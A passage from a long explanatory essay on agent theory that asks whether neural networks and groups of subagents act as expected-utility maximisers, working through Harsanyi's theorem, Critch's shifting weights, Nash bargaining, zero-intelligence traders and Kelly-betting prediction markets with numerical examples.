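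But Sandmann and colleagues also found that the caution doesn't serve a rival goal. On the missed puzzles, the search that produces Leela's training targets would have put 93.1 per cent of its weight on the correct move. In 97 per cent of cases, Leela's own estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. The caution is a heuristic that usually helps but fails on these puzzles. Wyeth could reasonably expect further training to weaken it in such positions. For now, the move-choosing network as a whole doesn't perfectly maximise even its own estimate of value.

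*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions.

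Using probes, the researchers could predict from each square's activations which way the agent would later push a box off it. Together these predictions formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. To test whether the routes affected the agent's behaviour, the researchers wrote a longer route into the activations. The agent then walked the long way round in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with about 30 per cent when they used random directions. It pushed a box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts.

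*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how a network of the same type builds its routes. Small sets of weights extend a path by one square at a time. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps so that another path can replace it. Where two paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers erased the network's memory in the 59 channels that store paths, it solved 58 per cent fewer levels. When they erased its memory in the 37 other channels, it solved only about 10 per cent fewer.

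None of these rules uses information from the whole board or compares complete plans. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so the network tends to turn only when it can't continue. Bush and colleagues observed the agent evaluating a blocked route and abandoning it for a longer one, but even this seems to come at least partly from negative values passing between neighbouring squares. The network plans, and its planning components are heuristics. It is still unclear whether the network is also a maximiser, because neither team changed the rewards to see whether its plans would change without retraining.

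We also can't infer a limit on a network's foresight directly from its parts. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) shows how to construct a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead with k layers. Increasing the number of layers from six to ten therefore extends its foresight from nine steps to 129. The Sokoban network has only three layers, but it runs them repeatedly. When Bush and colleagues made it wait five turns before moving, its plans kept improving over the fifteen extra rounds of computation, although its parts stayed the same.

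## Rebuilding the whole from maximisers

Even if every terminal unit is a maximiser, the whole may not be, as with the three voters whose majority preferences run in a circle. But majority voting is a crude way to combine preferences, and units that can strike better deals may form a whole with more orderly preferences. How orderly those preferences are depends a great deal on whether the units agree about the facts.

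### Subagents that share their beliefs

The economist John Harsanyi proved the basic result in 1955. His theorem has three premises. Each member of a group obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so does the group as a whole. Also, whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent too, a condition that economists call Pareto indifference. The group's utility function must then have the form

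U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + constant

where the u's are the members' utility functions and the w's are fixed weights. The version in *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds that the group must prefer one option to another if some members do and nobody objects, which makes every weight positive.

A group of two, Alice and Bob, shows why a weighted sum is the only possibility. Any lottery gives Alice some expected utility x and Bob some expected utility y. Two lotteries with the same x and y leave both of them indifferent, so the group's verdict can depend only on the pair (x, y). A fair coin toss between a lottery with the pair (1, 0) and one with the pair (0, 1) has the pair (0.5, 0.5). Because the group is a maximiser, it must value the toss halfway between the two lotteries. If it values them at 0.6 and 0.4, it must value the toss at 0.5. The same reasoning applies to any two lotteries at any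 odds, so the group's value changes in a straight line between any two points. Only a weighted sum of x and y, plus a constant, does that everywhere.

This rules out a bonus for equality. A sure outcome that gives each of them 0.5 has the same pair of expected utilities as the coin toss, so the group can't prefer the sure outcome, even though one of them is bound to lose the toss.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) proves the theorem with a table that has a row for each individual and a column for each alternative. The group's utilities form another row, which must be a sum of multiples of the individual rows. If the individuals' tastes are diverse enough, every possible row is such a sum. So when there are few alternatives and the individuals' tastes vary widely, the theorem rules out only groups that would need a negative weight for someone. This also means we can usually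 write an agent's utility function as a weighted sum in many ways, so finding one such sum is no evidence that the agent contains those particular subagents.

The theorem doesn't fix the weights. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that it can't guarantee equal weights, because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if a group's preferences violate the Pareto conditions only slightly, its utility function is still close to a weighted sum. This result matters for brains and networks, which probably satisfy none of the premises exactly.

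A larger limitation for our question is that Harsanyi assumes the group is a maximiser. His theorem describes which maximiser it must be, so we can't use it to show that subagents will form one.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) fills this gap with a different argument. A policy is Pareto-optimal if nobody can gain from a change to it without someone else losing. The paper proves that every such policy maximises some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. For a group of two, we can plot each policy as a point, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. Since the pair can always choose between two policies at random, the points fill a shape without dents. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper right edge of this shape, and we can draw a straight line through that point with the whole shape on one side. The slope of the line gives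 the weights. An observer can therefore describe any Pareto-optimal policy as the choice of a single maximiser, even if Alice and Bob reached it by haggling.

### Alice, Bob and the cake

Ngo attacked this conclusion in 2025 with an example. Alice and Bob each have a utility that is linear in cake, so that a second slice is worth as much as the first. They want to merge into one maximiser whose utility is a weighted average of theirs. If Alice's weight is 0.6 and she gets a share s of one cake, the merged agent's utility is

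0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s

which is highest when Alice gets everything. If Bob has the larger weight, he gets everything. With equal weights the total is 0.5 for every division, so the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cake, and the smallest bribe can sway it. Ngo finds all three results unsatisfactory. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for control, but a maximiser never prefers a toss between two options to both of them, and whoever loses the toss has a strong reason to back out.

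One reply was that people with truly linear utilities would be happy with the third result. Suppose two people share a budget for cake, and delivery costs more to one of them, with each equally likely to be the one it costs more to reach. The budget buys ten cakes for the person who is cheaper to supply or eight for the other. If they split it evenly, one gets five cakes and the other four, so each expects 4.5. An agent that gives them equal weights spends the whole budget on the person who is cheaper to supply, so each expects five. Before they know who that is, both prefer the agent that ignores fairness.

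The all-or-nothing results also disappear when extra cake is worth less and less. Suppose a share s has utility √s. With weights w for Alice and 1 − w for Bob, the merged agent gives Alice

s = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

of the cake. Equal weights give her half, and a weight of 0.6 gives her about 69 per cent. The pair can reach any division they like by choosing the weights.

Another commenter argued from Pareto-optimality that two merging agents should pick a policy on the edge of what they can jointly achieve, since otherwise both could do better, and that only a maximiser does this. If the edge is straight at the point they want, as it is with linear utilities, they can toss a coin to decide which maximiser to become. If it curves, they can become a maximiser without a coin toss. The commenter expected curved edges for agents with realistic preferences.

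Ngo accepted the point about linear utilities but replied that the approach breaks down as soon as the bargaining is less than ideal. Each party has a reason to lie, for instance by overstating how hard it is to supply them with cake. If Alice and Bob have square-root utilities and the merged agent maximises the sum of the utilities they report, Bob can raise his share from 50 to 80 per cent by doubling his reported utility. Either party will also want to leave the deal if it learns that it will get no more cake. Outsiders can interfere too. For example, a friend of Alice's could divert Bob's resources to her by offering the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them.

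One commenter described an idea from Tim Freeman for making the merger safe. Two programs jointly watch the construction of a replacement whose code both can check, then hand over their resources to it. Ngo replied that this works only if the code contains an explicit utility function, which a neural network's weights don't. A party could also change itself to make a false claim true. If Bob claims that he gets furious without cake, for example, he might gain by turning himself into someone who really does.

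*Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) cites a result by Eric Bahel and Yves Sprumont on rules that choose for a group under uncertainty. If such a rule respects unanimity and never rewards anyone for misreporting beliefs or tastes, in each state of the world it must let a single member decide. This gives Alice and Bob no reason to lie, but it rules out the even split they would both prefer if they had square-root utilities.

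Lying and reneging are serious problems for people and countries but hardly matter for terminal units. A unit that picks up cups can't overstate its utilities to the unit that recognises shapes, because it has no representation of that unit, and neither can leave. Training also adjusts both to improve the same result. Ngo's answer therefore applies only to subagents with some understanding of their situation, such as worldviews. At the bottom of the hierarchy, the merger into a weighted sum could still go ahead.

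### Subagents that disagree about the facts

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that Harsanyi's theorem requires the group and all its members to use the same probabilities, and fails if each has its own. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that if people differ in both beliefs and tastes, a group that respects their unanimous preferences and maximises expected utility must have a dictator. Philippe Mongin extended their work in the 1990s.

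A small example illustrates most of the reasoning. Alice thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.8, and Bob thinks it is 0.2. As before, each person's utility is linear in the amount of cake they get, with a whole cake worth 1. The group assigns rain a probability p, and weights Alice's utility by w and Bob's by 1 − w.

Consider a gamble that gives Alice a cake if it rains, while Bob gets nothing whatever happens. Alice is indifferent between this gamble and a sure 0.8 of a cake for herself, and Bob gets nothing in either case. Since neither has a preference, the group can't have one, so

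w × p = w × 0.8

Unless Alice's weight is zero, p must be 0.8. But we can run the same argument with a gamble that pays only Bob, which gives

(1 − w) × p = (1 − w) × 0.2

and so p must be 0.2 unless Bob's weight is zero. The two can't both be right, so one of them has no weight, and the group simply adopts the other's beliefs and tastes.

The proof relies on gambles that matter to one member but not to the other. If Alice and Bob wanted the same things and disagreed only about the weather, no such gambles would exist, and the group could average their probabilities without overruling anything they agree on. A brain whose parts share one goal but have seen different evidence could therefore still be a maximiser in the ordinary sense.

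Relaxing the rules for the group's beliefs does not reliably avoid the impossibility. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) considers people whose beliefs are vaguer than a single probability, and finds that the impossibility returns if one person's most plausible belief differs even slightly from the others'. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) lets each person hold a set of probability distributions, and also requires that the group rank one option at least as high as another only if some member does. The group can then respect everyone's preferences only if they all hold the same single distribution. Even if they share a set of several distributions, one of them must be a dictator.

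Critch avoided this problem by letting the group's priorities change. Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow and Bob thinks there is a 20% chance. They can agree today that tomorrow's cake goes entirely to Alice if it rains and entirely to Bob if it doesn't. Each then expects 0.8 of a cake, whereas an even split gives each of them 0.5. Their forecasts can't both be right, but each prefers the deal given their own forecast, so any arrangement without something like it misses a gain that both would want.

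An agent with fixed weights can't reliably carry out such a deal. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove this with a cake whose colour nobody cares about. Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. If Alice gets the cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from sharing. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below 1/3 and gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above 2/3. Between these values it cuts the cake in half, whatever its colour. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 the robot is indifferent between two divisions and could use the colour to break the tie, but one of the two people still expects at most 20.

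What Pareto-optimality requires is a rule for changing the weights:

new weight of a member ∝ old weight × probability that the member gave to what happened

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and it rains. Her weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and his becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 80 and 20 per cent after rescaling. With linear utilities, she gets the whole cake. With square-root utilities, she gets about 94 per cent of it. In the square-root case, each of them expected a utility of 0.82 beforehand, compared with 0.71 from an even split. The agent must also use each person's own probabilities to judge how good an action is for that person.

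If it rains three days in a row, and Alice and Bob gave each day the same odds as before, her weight is 64 times his. Ngo welcomes the result as support for coalitional agency, since influence passes to whichever subagent predicts best. But it also makes his worry about reneging worse, because after three wet days Bob has almost no say and would gain by leaving. Critch and Russell also require both parties to remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled. They assume that each party knows what the other believes and has already decided not to change its own mind. Two parts of one brain with access to the same evidence might never reach such a stable disagreement.

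Critch proves that an agent with shifting weights is still a maximiser, but in a larger, partly fictional world. In that world, before anything else happens, a hidden coin lands on Alice or Bob with probabilities equal to their starting weights. Events then follow the probabilities of whoever it lands on, and only that person's utility counts. The agent never sees the coin, but it can use Bayes' rule to infer from events which way the coin landed. With equal weights, the agent's probability of rain is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If it rains, the probability that the coin landed on Alice rises to 0.8, so the agent gives her the cake.

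This agent has one probability distribution and one utility function. It doesn't contradict Mongin's theorem, because Mongin's groups value outcomes by what happens to people, while this agent's utility also depends on an imaginary coin. Critch admits that the coin is a fiction and that tying facts to values this way looks like a mistake, but suggests it may resemble how people feel when experience seems to answer a moral question for them.

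Critch's construction is less empty than Shah's recipe, since its probabilities and utilities come from the members and lead to a definite prediction. We could test that prediction by showing the agent evidence about something that matters to neither Alice nor Bob, such as the colour of the cake, and checking whether its priorities change. An ordinary maximiser's priorities would stay the same.

### Committees in which everyone has a veto

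So far, the whole has always either preferred one option to another or been indifferent between them. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, considered wholes that sometimes do neither. His example is an agent that prefers both pepperoni and mushroom pizza to plain cheese, but won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. An indifferent agent would make either swap for a tiny payment, but this one wouldn't. It doesn't rank the two toppings, even as equal, so it violates the completeness axiom, and no utility function over toppings describes it. Yet nobody can take its money by leading it through a cycle of trades, as they can with the car buyer.

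Wentworth observed that a committee of two behaves this way if one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and each can veto any swap. He argued that a large enough committee of maximisers with vetoes can represent any preferences that contain no circles, as long as there are finitely many options. He thought such committees might describe people better than a single utility function does, partly because what people want often depends on how they got where they are. A traveller, for example, may prefer New York to Boston when she comes from Washington, but Boston to New York when she comes from Philadelphia. Like the proof by Lee, Kondor and Ngo, his argument shows that an agent can be described as a committee, which is weaker than showing that it contains one. An agent may also leave a choice open for other reasons, such as a lack of time to think.

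Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. Nate Soares, who writes on AI safety, had persuaded him that such a committee wouldn't last, in a conversation that Soares retells in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Wentworth and David Lorell set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), with these utilities for two friends who share a pizza:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
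| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and the two vetoed swaps together would take them from mushroom to pepperoni.

Suppose that half the time the friends have a mushroom pizza and somebody offers to swap it for anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and somebody offers to swap it for pepperoni. With vetoes they refuse every offer, so John averages 1.5 and David 2. If they sign a contract to waive both vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, so John averages 2 and David 2.5. Over the long run, the contract replaces all their mushroom with pepperoni and leaves the amount of anchovy unchanged.

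The contract has to benefit both John and David. If pepperoni is offered three times as often as anchovy, waiving both vetoes lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. If David waives his veto with a probability of only 1/3, the share of anchovy stays at 75 per cent, and John's average rises from 1.25 to 1.5 and David's from 2.5 to 2.75. They argue that a committee has a reason to sign such contracts until its preferences are complete enough for a utility function to represent them, at which point it is a maximiser.

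They don't claim a rigorous proof. The friends in their model look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they respond to offers. This is odd for people, though less odd for parts shaped by evolution. David and John also need to agree on how often each offer will come. If they don't, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, although bets like those Critch describes might help.

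Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown, rejected the conclusion in a comment on *Why Not Subagents*. He objected that Wentworth and Lorell consider only one way to decide with incomplete preferences, in which the committee refuses any option that some member ranks below the current one. That rule wastes opportunities, but other rules needn't. Suppose the friends have mushroom and know they can swap it for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. If they compare whole plans rather than single swaps, both will vote for the plan that ends in pepperoni, without having to form a joint preference between anchovy and anything else.

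Thornley's objection is compatible with Critch's geometry. In any one problem, a Pareto-optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities, but the weights can differ from problem to problem. A committee could therefore act like a different maximiser in each problem.

This freedom can leave both friends worse off. Suppose that on Monday they can give either 3 units of utility to John or 1 to David, and on Tuesday either 1 to John or 3 to David. If David gets his way on Monday and John on Tuesday, neither choice is wasteful by itself, yet each of them ends up with 1 when both could have had 3. They would have avoided this by bargaining over both days together, which amounts to using the same weights on both. The more problems a committee can foresee and settle in one agreement, the closer it comes to having a single utility function. Ngo thinks real bargainers can foresee very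 few of the problems they will face, and he would rather have them agree on a method of deciding, such as a vote or an auction.

The members of a high-level committee may themselves be committees that leave some choices undecided. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) represents such a member by a set of utility functions, where the member prefers one option to another only if all the functions agree. Under the paper's conditions, if all the members have the same set, the whole committee must have that set too, so it can't settle any choice that every member leaves undecided.

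### Fairness and the independence axiom

Garrabrant, whom Wyeth cites on kidneys, thinks a group can have good reasons to violate the independence axiom. *On The Independence Axiom* calls the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms relatively uncontroversial and argues that the theorem depends very heavily on independence.

Garrabrant treats a married couple, Alice and Bob, as a single agent. Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if those are the only choices, they will move to Boston. Then Bob hears of a job in California that he would love and that Alice would find about as good as Boston. He has an 80 per cent chance of getting it. The couple agree to move to California if he does and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because the chance of California already benefits Bob so much. This breaks the independence axiom, because the couple prefer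 Boston to Atlanta when those are the only choices, but prefer Atlanta to Boston as the fallback to the same 80 per cent chance of California.

A rule from bargaining theory produces these choices. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should pick the deal with the highest product of their gains, where each person's gain is measured from what they would get without a deal. Suppose the gains are:

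| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 |
| Boston | 2 | 2.5 |
| California | 2 | 10 |

Without California, Atlanta has a product of 3 × 1 = 3 and Boston has 2 × 2.5 = 5, so Alice and Bob choose Boston. With an 80 per cent chance of California, falling back on Atlanta gives Alice 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 and Bob 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, for a product of about 18. Falling back on Boston gives them 2 and 8.5, for a product of 17, so they choose Atlanta as the fallback.

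Garrabrant's geometric rationality generalises this. A geometrically rational agent maximises the geometric average of its parts' expected utilities, which for two equally weighted parts is the square root of their product. An ordinary maximiser is the special case in which one part has all the weight. A geometrically rational agent sometimes prefers a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes. For example, if two people each get utility 1 from having a cake that can't be cut and 0 from going without, giving it to either person makes the product of their expected utilities zero, while a coin toss makes it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

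Maximising the product also removes one incentive to lie. If Bob doubles all his reported gains, every product doubles and the choice stays the same. With a sum, the same lie raised his share of the cake to 80 per cent. He can still gain by exaggerating how well he would do without a deal.

The usual objection is that a couple like this will pay for nothing. Suppose Bob doesn't get the job. Only Atlanta and Boston remain, and the couple used to prefer Boston when those were the only choices, so they should be willing to pay a little to switch to Boston. If they do, they end up with the fallback they rejected at the start, minus the payment. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* defends independence with this kind of argument about sequential choices. Garrabrant answers that the couple won't pay. They stick to the plan they made when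 California was still possible, because its fairness depended on what Bob stood to gain there.

One of Garrabrant's readers objected that Bob should pay Alice to accept Boston, which could make both better off. Garrabrant replied that he had chosen a decision too big for that. Another reader pointed out that a utility function can describe the couple if it treats "Atlanta after Bob had a chance at the job" as a different outcome from "Atlanta". That is true, but we would need a new function whenever the couple's prospects change, which is a milder form of the problem with Shah's recipe.

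The Nash bargain is Pareto-optimal, so it maximises a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities, with each person's weight inversely proportional to their expected gain. When Boston and Atlanta are the only choices, Alice has about 56 per cent of the weight. The chance of California raises this to 79 per cent. If the couple keep these weights after Bob fails to get the job, Atlanta scores 0.79 × 3 + 0.21 × 1 = 2.58 and Boston scores about 2.1, so they move to Atlanta without regret. Once they agree on a plan, they act exactly like a maximiser. They break independence only when we compare the plans they would make in different situations.

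### Choosing a leader at random

Wyeth named Garrabrant's version of Nash bargaining as the best candidate for a truly coalitional agent. He accepted that such an agent isn't a maximiser but thought it would be unstable, since its subagents might pick a leader at random and let it rule. The whole would then be a maximiser with the leader's utility function. Ngo replied that choosing a leader at random is very far from Pareto-optimal. He conceded that coalitions can collapse, as democracies sometimes do, but thought that countries that become dictatorships tend to be overtaken by those that don't.

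We can check Ngo's reply with one cake and two subagents. A random leader takes the whole cake, so each subagent has an even chance of a utility of 1 and expects 0.5. What they would get from an even split depends on their utility functions:

| Utility of a share s | Expected utility with a random leader | Utility of an even split |
|---|---|---|
| s² | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| s | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| s^0.75 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
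| √s | 0.5 | 0.71 |

With square-root utilities Ngo is right, because both subagents do much worse under a random leader than with an even split. With linear utilities a random leader is as good as an even split, and no division of the cake is better for both. If half a cake is worth less than half as much as a whole one, as when a share s has utility s², the subagents should prefer a random leader. His reply therefore depends on how quickly extra cake loses value.

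How well a random leader works also depends on whether the subagents want the same thing. If Alice wants only the cake and Bob wants only the tea, both can have everything they want. A random leader who takes one and discards the other again gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, when both could have had 1. Units with bounded scope often differ in this way. A unit that recognises shapes and a unit that picks up cups mostly need different things, so either would make a bad leader, even if its utility were linear.

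But Wyeth's conclusion may still hold even if a random leader is wasteful. With square-root utilities, a maximiser that weights both subagents equally would choose an even split. So if the subagents give up the random leader for a better deal, they may still become a conventional maximiser that serves them both. To argue that the whole would still be recognisable as a coalition, Ngo needs the other obstacles: lies, broken promises and unforeseen problems.

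The leader could also change from one decision to the next. Suppose there are a hundred small cakes instead of one large one, and a separate coin toss decides which subagent controls each. If each subagent's utility is the square root of its total share, each now has an expected utility of almost exactly 0.71, because each is likely to get close to half the cake over a hundred tosses. An observer who watched only a few of these decisions would see an agent that switches between serving Alice and serving Bob. Over all hundred decisions, the agent does about 0.1 per cent worse than a maximiser with equal weights.

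## Rebuilding the whole from heuristics

Switches that follow fixed rules can compute expected utilities, but only because an engineer planned how they fit together. It is less obvious that crude rules can form a coherent whole without such a plan. Economists have studied this question using markets, where nobody is in charge and a researcher can replace the traders with very simple programs.

### Traders that bid at random

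In the late 1980s the economist Shyam Sunder taught a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. His students traded an imaginary good in a double auction, in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade happens whenever a bid reaches an ask. The students then wrote programs to trade in their place, and asked Sunder to enter one too. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that he and his colleague Dan Gode wrote a strategy in a single line of code. A seller asks a random price between the good's cost and $200, and a buyer bids a random price between zero and what the good is worth to them. The program has no memory, doesn't learn and doesn't look for the best price. Yet when twelve copies of it traded with each other, they captured about 99 per cent of the available profit. Gode and Sunder spent months searching their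 software for a mistake that would explain this result.

Gode and Sunder published the result in 1993 and called the programs "zero-intelligence" traders. Duffy (2004) describes the design in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*. The programs, six buyers and six sellers, traded in 30-second periods, and a group of people traded under otherwise the same conditions in four-minute periods. Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the traders' total profit as a share of the maximum possible. For example, if a seller with a cost of $40 sells to a buyer who values the good at $100, the trade creates $60 of profit, however the two divide it. If a buyer who values it at $70 gets it instead, the trade creates only $30, so efficiency is 50 per cent.

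| Traders | Average efficiency |
|---|---|
| Programs with random offers, including loss-making ones | 78.3% |
| Programs with random offers that never risk a loss | 98.7% |
| People | 97.6% |

A market with 100 per cent efficiency allocates goods exactly as a maximiser would if its utility were the sum of everyone's profits. The second group of programs came very close to 100 per cent efficiency, although none of them maximised anything.

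A small auction helps explain why. Alice values a good at $100 and Bob values it at $50. Each bids a random amount between zero and their own value, and the higher bid wins. Bob wins a quarter of the time and wastes $50 each time he does, for an average of $12.50 per auction. If Bob valued the good at $90, he would win 45 per cent of the time but waste only $10, for an average of $4.50. If he valued it at $10, he would waste $90 but win only 5 per cent of the time, again averaging $4.50. The buyers most likely to outbid Alice therefore waste the least when they win.

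Sunder points out that this trade-off exists only in the market as a whole, since no trader weighs the profit from an offer against its chance of success. In a simple model, he and Gode showed that expected efficiency can't fall below 75 per cent even with an unlimited number of buyers like Bob, or below 81 per cent if sellers make random offers too. These bounds assume that traders can keep making offers. In a single round, the lower bound is only 50 per cent, because a random bid and a random ask may not meet.

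Later researchers found that the random traders' prices were much less impressive than their efficiency. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. It was 1.74 for programs that used past trades to estimate which offers would succeed and chose the most profitable on that basis. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that when supply and demand are asymmetric, even the average price among random traders can be far from the equilibrium price, at which supply equals demand.

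The random traders' prices do become steadier during a period, but Duffy explains that this is because the most valuable units tend to trade early, leaving a narrower range of possible prices. In one experiment he describes, Brewer and colleagues replaced each unit as soon as somebody traded it. Human traders' prices still settled down, but the random traders' prices didn't.

Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute where the efficiency comes from. Gode and Sunder described the ban on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes. But if a buyer has $200 and values the good at $80, an auctioneer can't stop her from bidding $150, because he doesn't know what the good is worth to her. Only the buyer can rule out that bid, so the restriction is a small piece of rationality inside each trader. Sunder calls it a very weak form of rationality, so the disagreement is more about how to describe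 the programs than about the programs themselves.

The programs are still heuristics. A program that values the good at $80 uses this value as a cue, and if the value drops to $40, it stops bidding above $40. But even when a seller would accept $5, the program is as likely to bid about $39 as about $6. The comparison with the first group of programs shows that the market's rules can't make up for every fault in the traders.

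A market of random traders may not be stable if one of them can learn. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman found the combinations of simple trading programs in which no trader would gain by switching to another simple program. A trader could still do better by switching to a program trained by reinforcement learning.

The random traders also know exactly what the good is worth to them, so their market is not evidence about beliefs. Jamal and Sunder (1996), in *Bayesian Equilibrium in Double Auctions Populated by Biased Heuristic Traders*, simulated markets for assets whose worth was uncertain. Some traders used Bayes' rule, and others used heuristics that psychologists have found to be biased, such as starting from a familiar number and adjusting it too little. The markets converged to the same equilibrium in both cases.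 Sunder and Jamal's follow-up, *Why do Biased Heuristics Approximate Bayes Rule in Double Auctions?*, explains mathematically why the repeated use of such heuristics comes close to Bayes' rule. The effect of a bias can fade over many steps. For example, a trader who moves her estimate only a fifth of the way towards a steady price each time will have closed about 99 per cent of the gap after twenty steps.

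### A betting market that follows Bayes' rule

In some betting markets the match with Bayes' rule is exact. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study markets in which everyone follows the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to bet. Suppose a share costs m dollars and pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. If a bettor thinks the probability of rain is p, and p is higher than m, she spends this fraction of her money on shares:

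(p − m) / (1 − m)

If p is lower than m, she instead spends (m − p) / m of her money on shares that cost 1 − m each and pay $1 if it stays dry.

The market is in balance when the two sides buy equal numbers of shares. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this happens when the price equals the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. Suppose Alice thinks the chance of rain is 0.8, Bob thinks it is 0.4, and each has $60. The price is then $0.60. Alice spends half her money, $30, on 50 shares in rain. Bob spends a third of his, $20, on 50 shares in dry weather at $0.40 each. Whatever the weather, 50 shares pay out, and the $50 that Alice and Bob have spent covers the payment:

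| | Alice | Bob | Alice's share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bet | $60 | $60 | 1/2 |
| If it rains | $80 | $40 | 2/3 |
| If it stays dry | $30 | $90 | 1/4 |

Compare an observer who believes that either Alice's or Bob's forecast is correct and gives each an even chance. If it rains, Bayes' rule raises the probability of Alice's forecast to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3

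which is exactly her share of the money. The same is true for any number of Kelly bettors and any probabilities. Money moves between them by the same rule that Critch derived for the weights in a Pareto-optimal policy.

If Alice and Bob each keep their odds for the next day, the new price is about $0.67 after rain and $0.50 after dry weather. The market's forecast has changed although neither bettor has changed their mind. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated this with 100 bettors whose beliefs were random and never changed. After an event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest bettors were those who gave it a probability of about 2/3. The distribution of wealth closely matched the beliefs of a single Bayesian who had started with no idea how common the event was and seen the same 15 results.

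Alice and Bob can be either heuristics or maximisers. They can follow the Kelly formula without comparing any alternatives, as heuristics would. But the formula also gives the bet that maximises the expected logarithm of a bettor's wealth, so they could equally well be maximisers. The price, the bets and the movement of money are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the market's Bayesian behaviour which kind of unit it consists of.

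To find out, we would have to change what a bettor wants. Suppose Alice suddenly needs $100 for a train ticket home, and any smaller sum is useless to her. A maximiser in her position would spend her whole $60 on 100 shares at $0.60 each, which gives her an 80 per cent chance of having the fare. Someone who just follows the Kelly formula would still spend $30 and end up with at most $80.

The units can't follow just any rule, however. Cautious gamblers often bet only a fixed fraction of what the Kelly formula recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that such a gambler bets as if her belief lay between her own forecast and the market's. In a simulation with bettors who staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price was close to an average that discounted older results by 4 per cent per round, rather than settling at the event's long-run frequency. A result from 50 rounds earlier had only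 about 13 per cent of the weight of the latest one. Such discounting might suit a world that keeps changing, but the simulated world stayed the same throughout.

Full Kelly bettors also give the market a guarantee that doesn't require any of their forecasts to be true. We can score a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so that lower scores are better. Over any number of rounds, the market's total score is worse than the best bettor's by at most

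ln(1 / that bettor's starting share of the money)

With 100 equally rich bettors, this is about 4.6. Over 1,000 rounds, that is less than 0.005 per round, even if an opponent who knows all the forecasts chooses the results. But the guarantee is only as good as the best bettor. If it always rains and nobody gives rain a probability above 0.8, the price never rises above $0.80. This is a mild form of the problem Bayesians have when realisability fails, meaning that the truth is not among their hypotheses.

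### Coherence in the limit

A betting market on the weather needs bettors with definite probabilities. *Logical induction* drops this requirement and lets almost any program trade. It is meant to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, which the Bayesian picture handles badly. The axioms of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, so a coherent reasoner must be certain of every theorem. Someone asked for the probability that a very distant digit of pi is a 7 would sensibly say 1/10, but because logic determines the digit, a coherent reasoner could only say 0 or 1.

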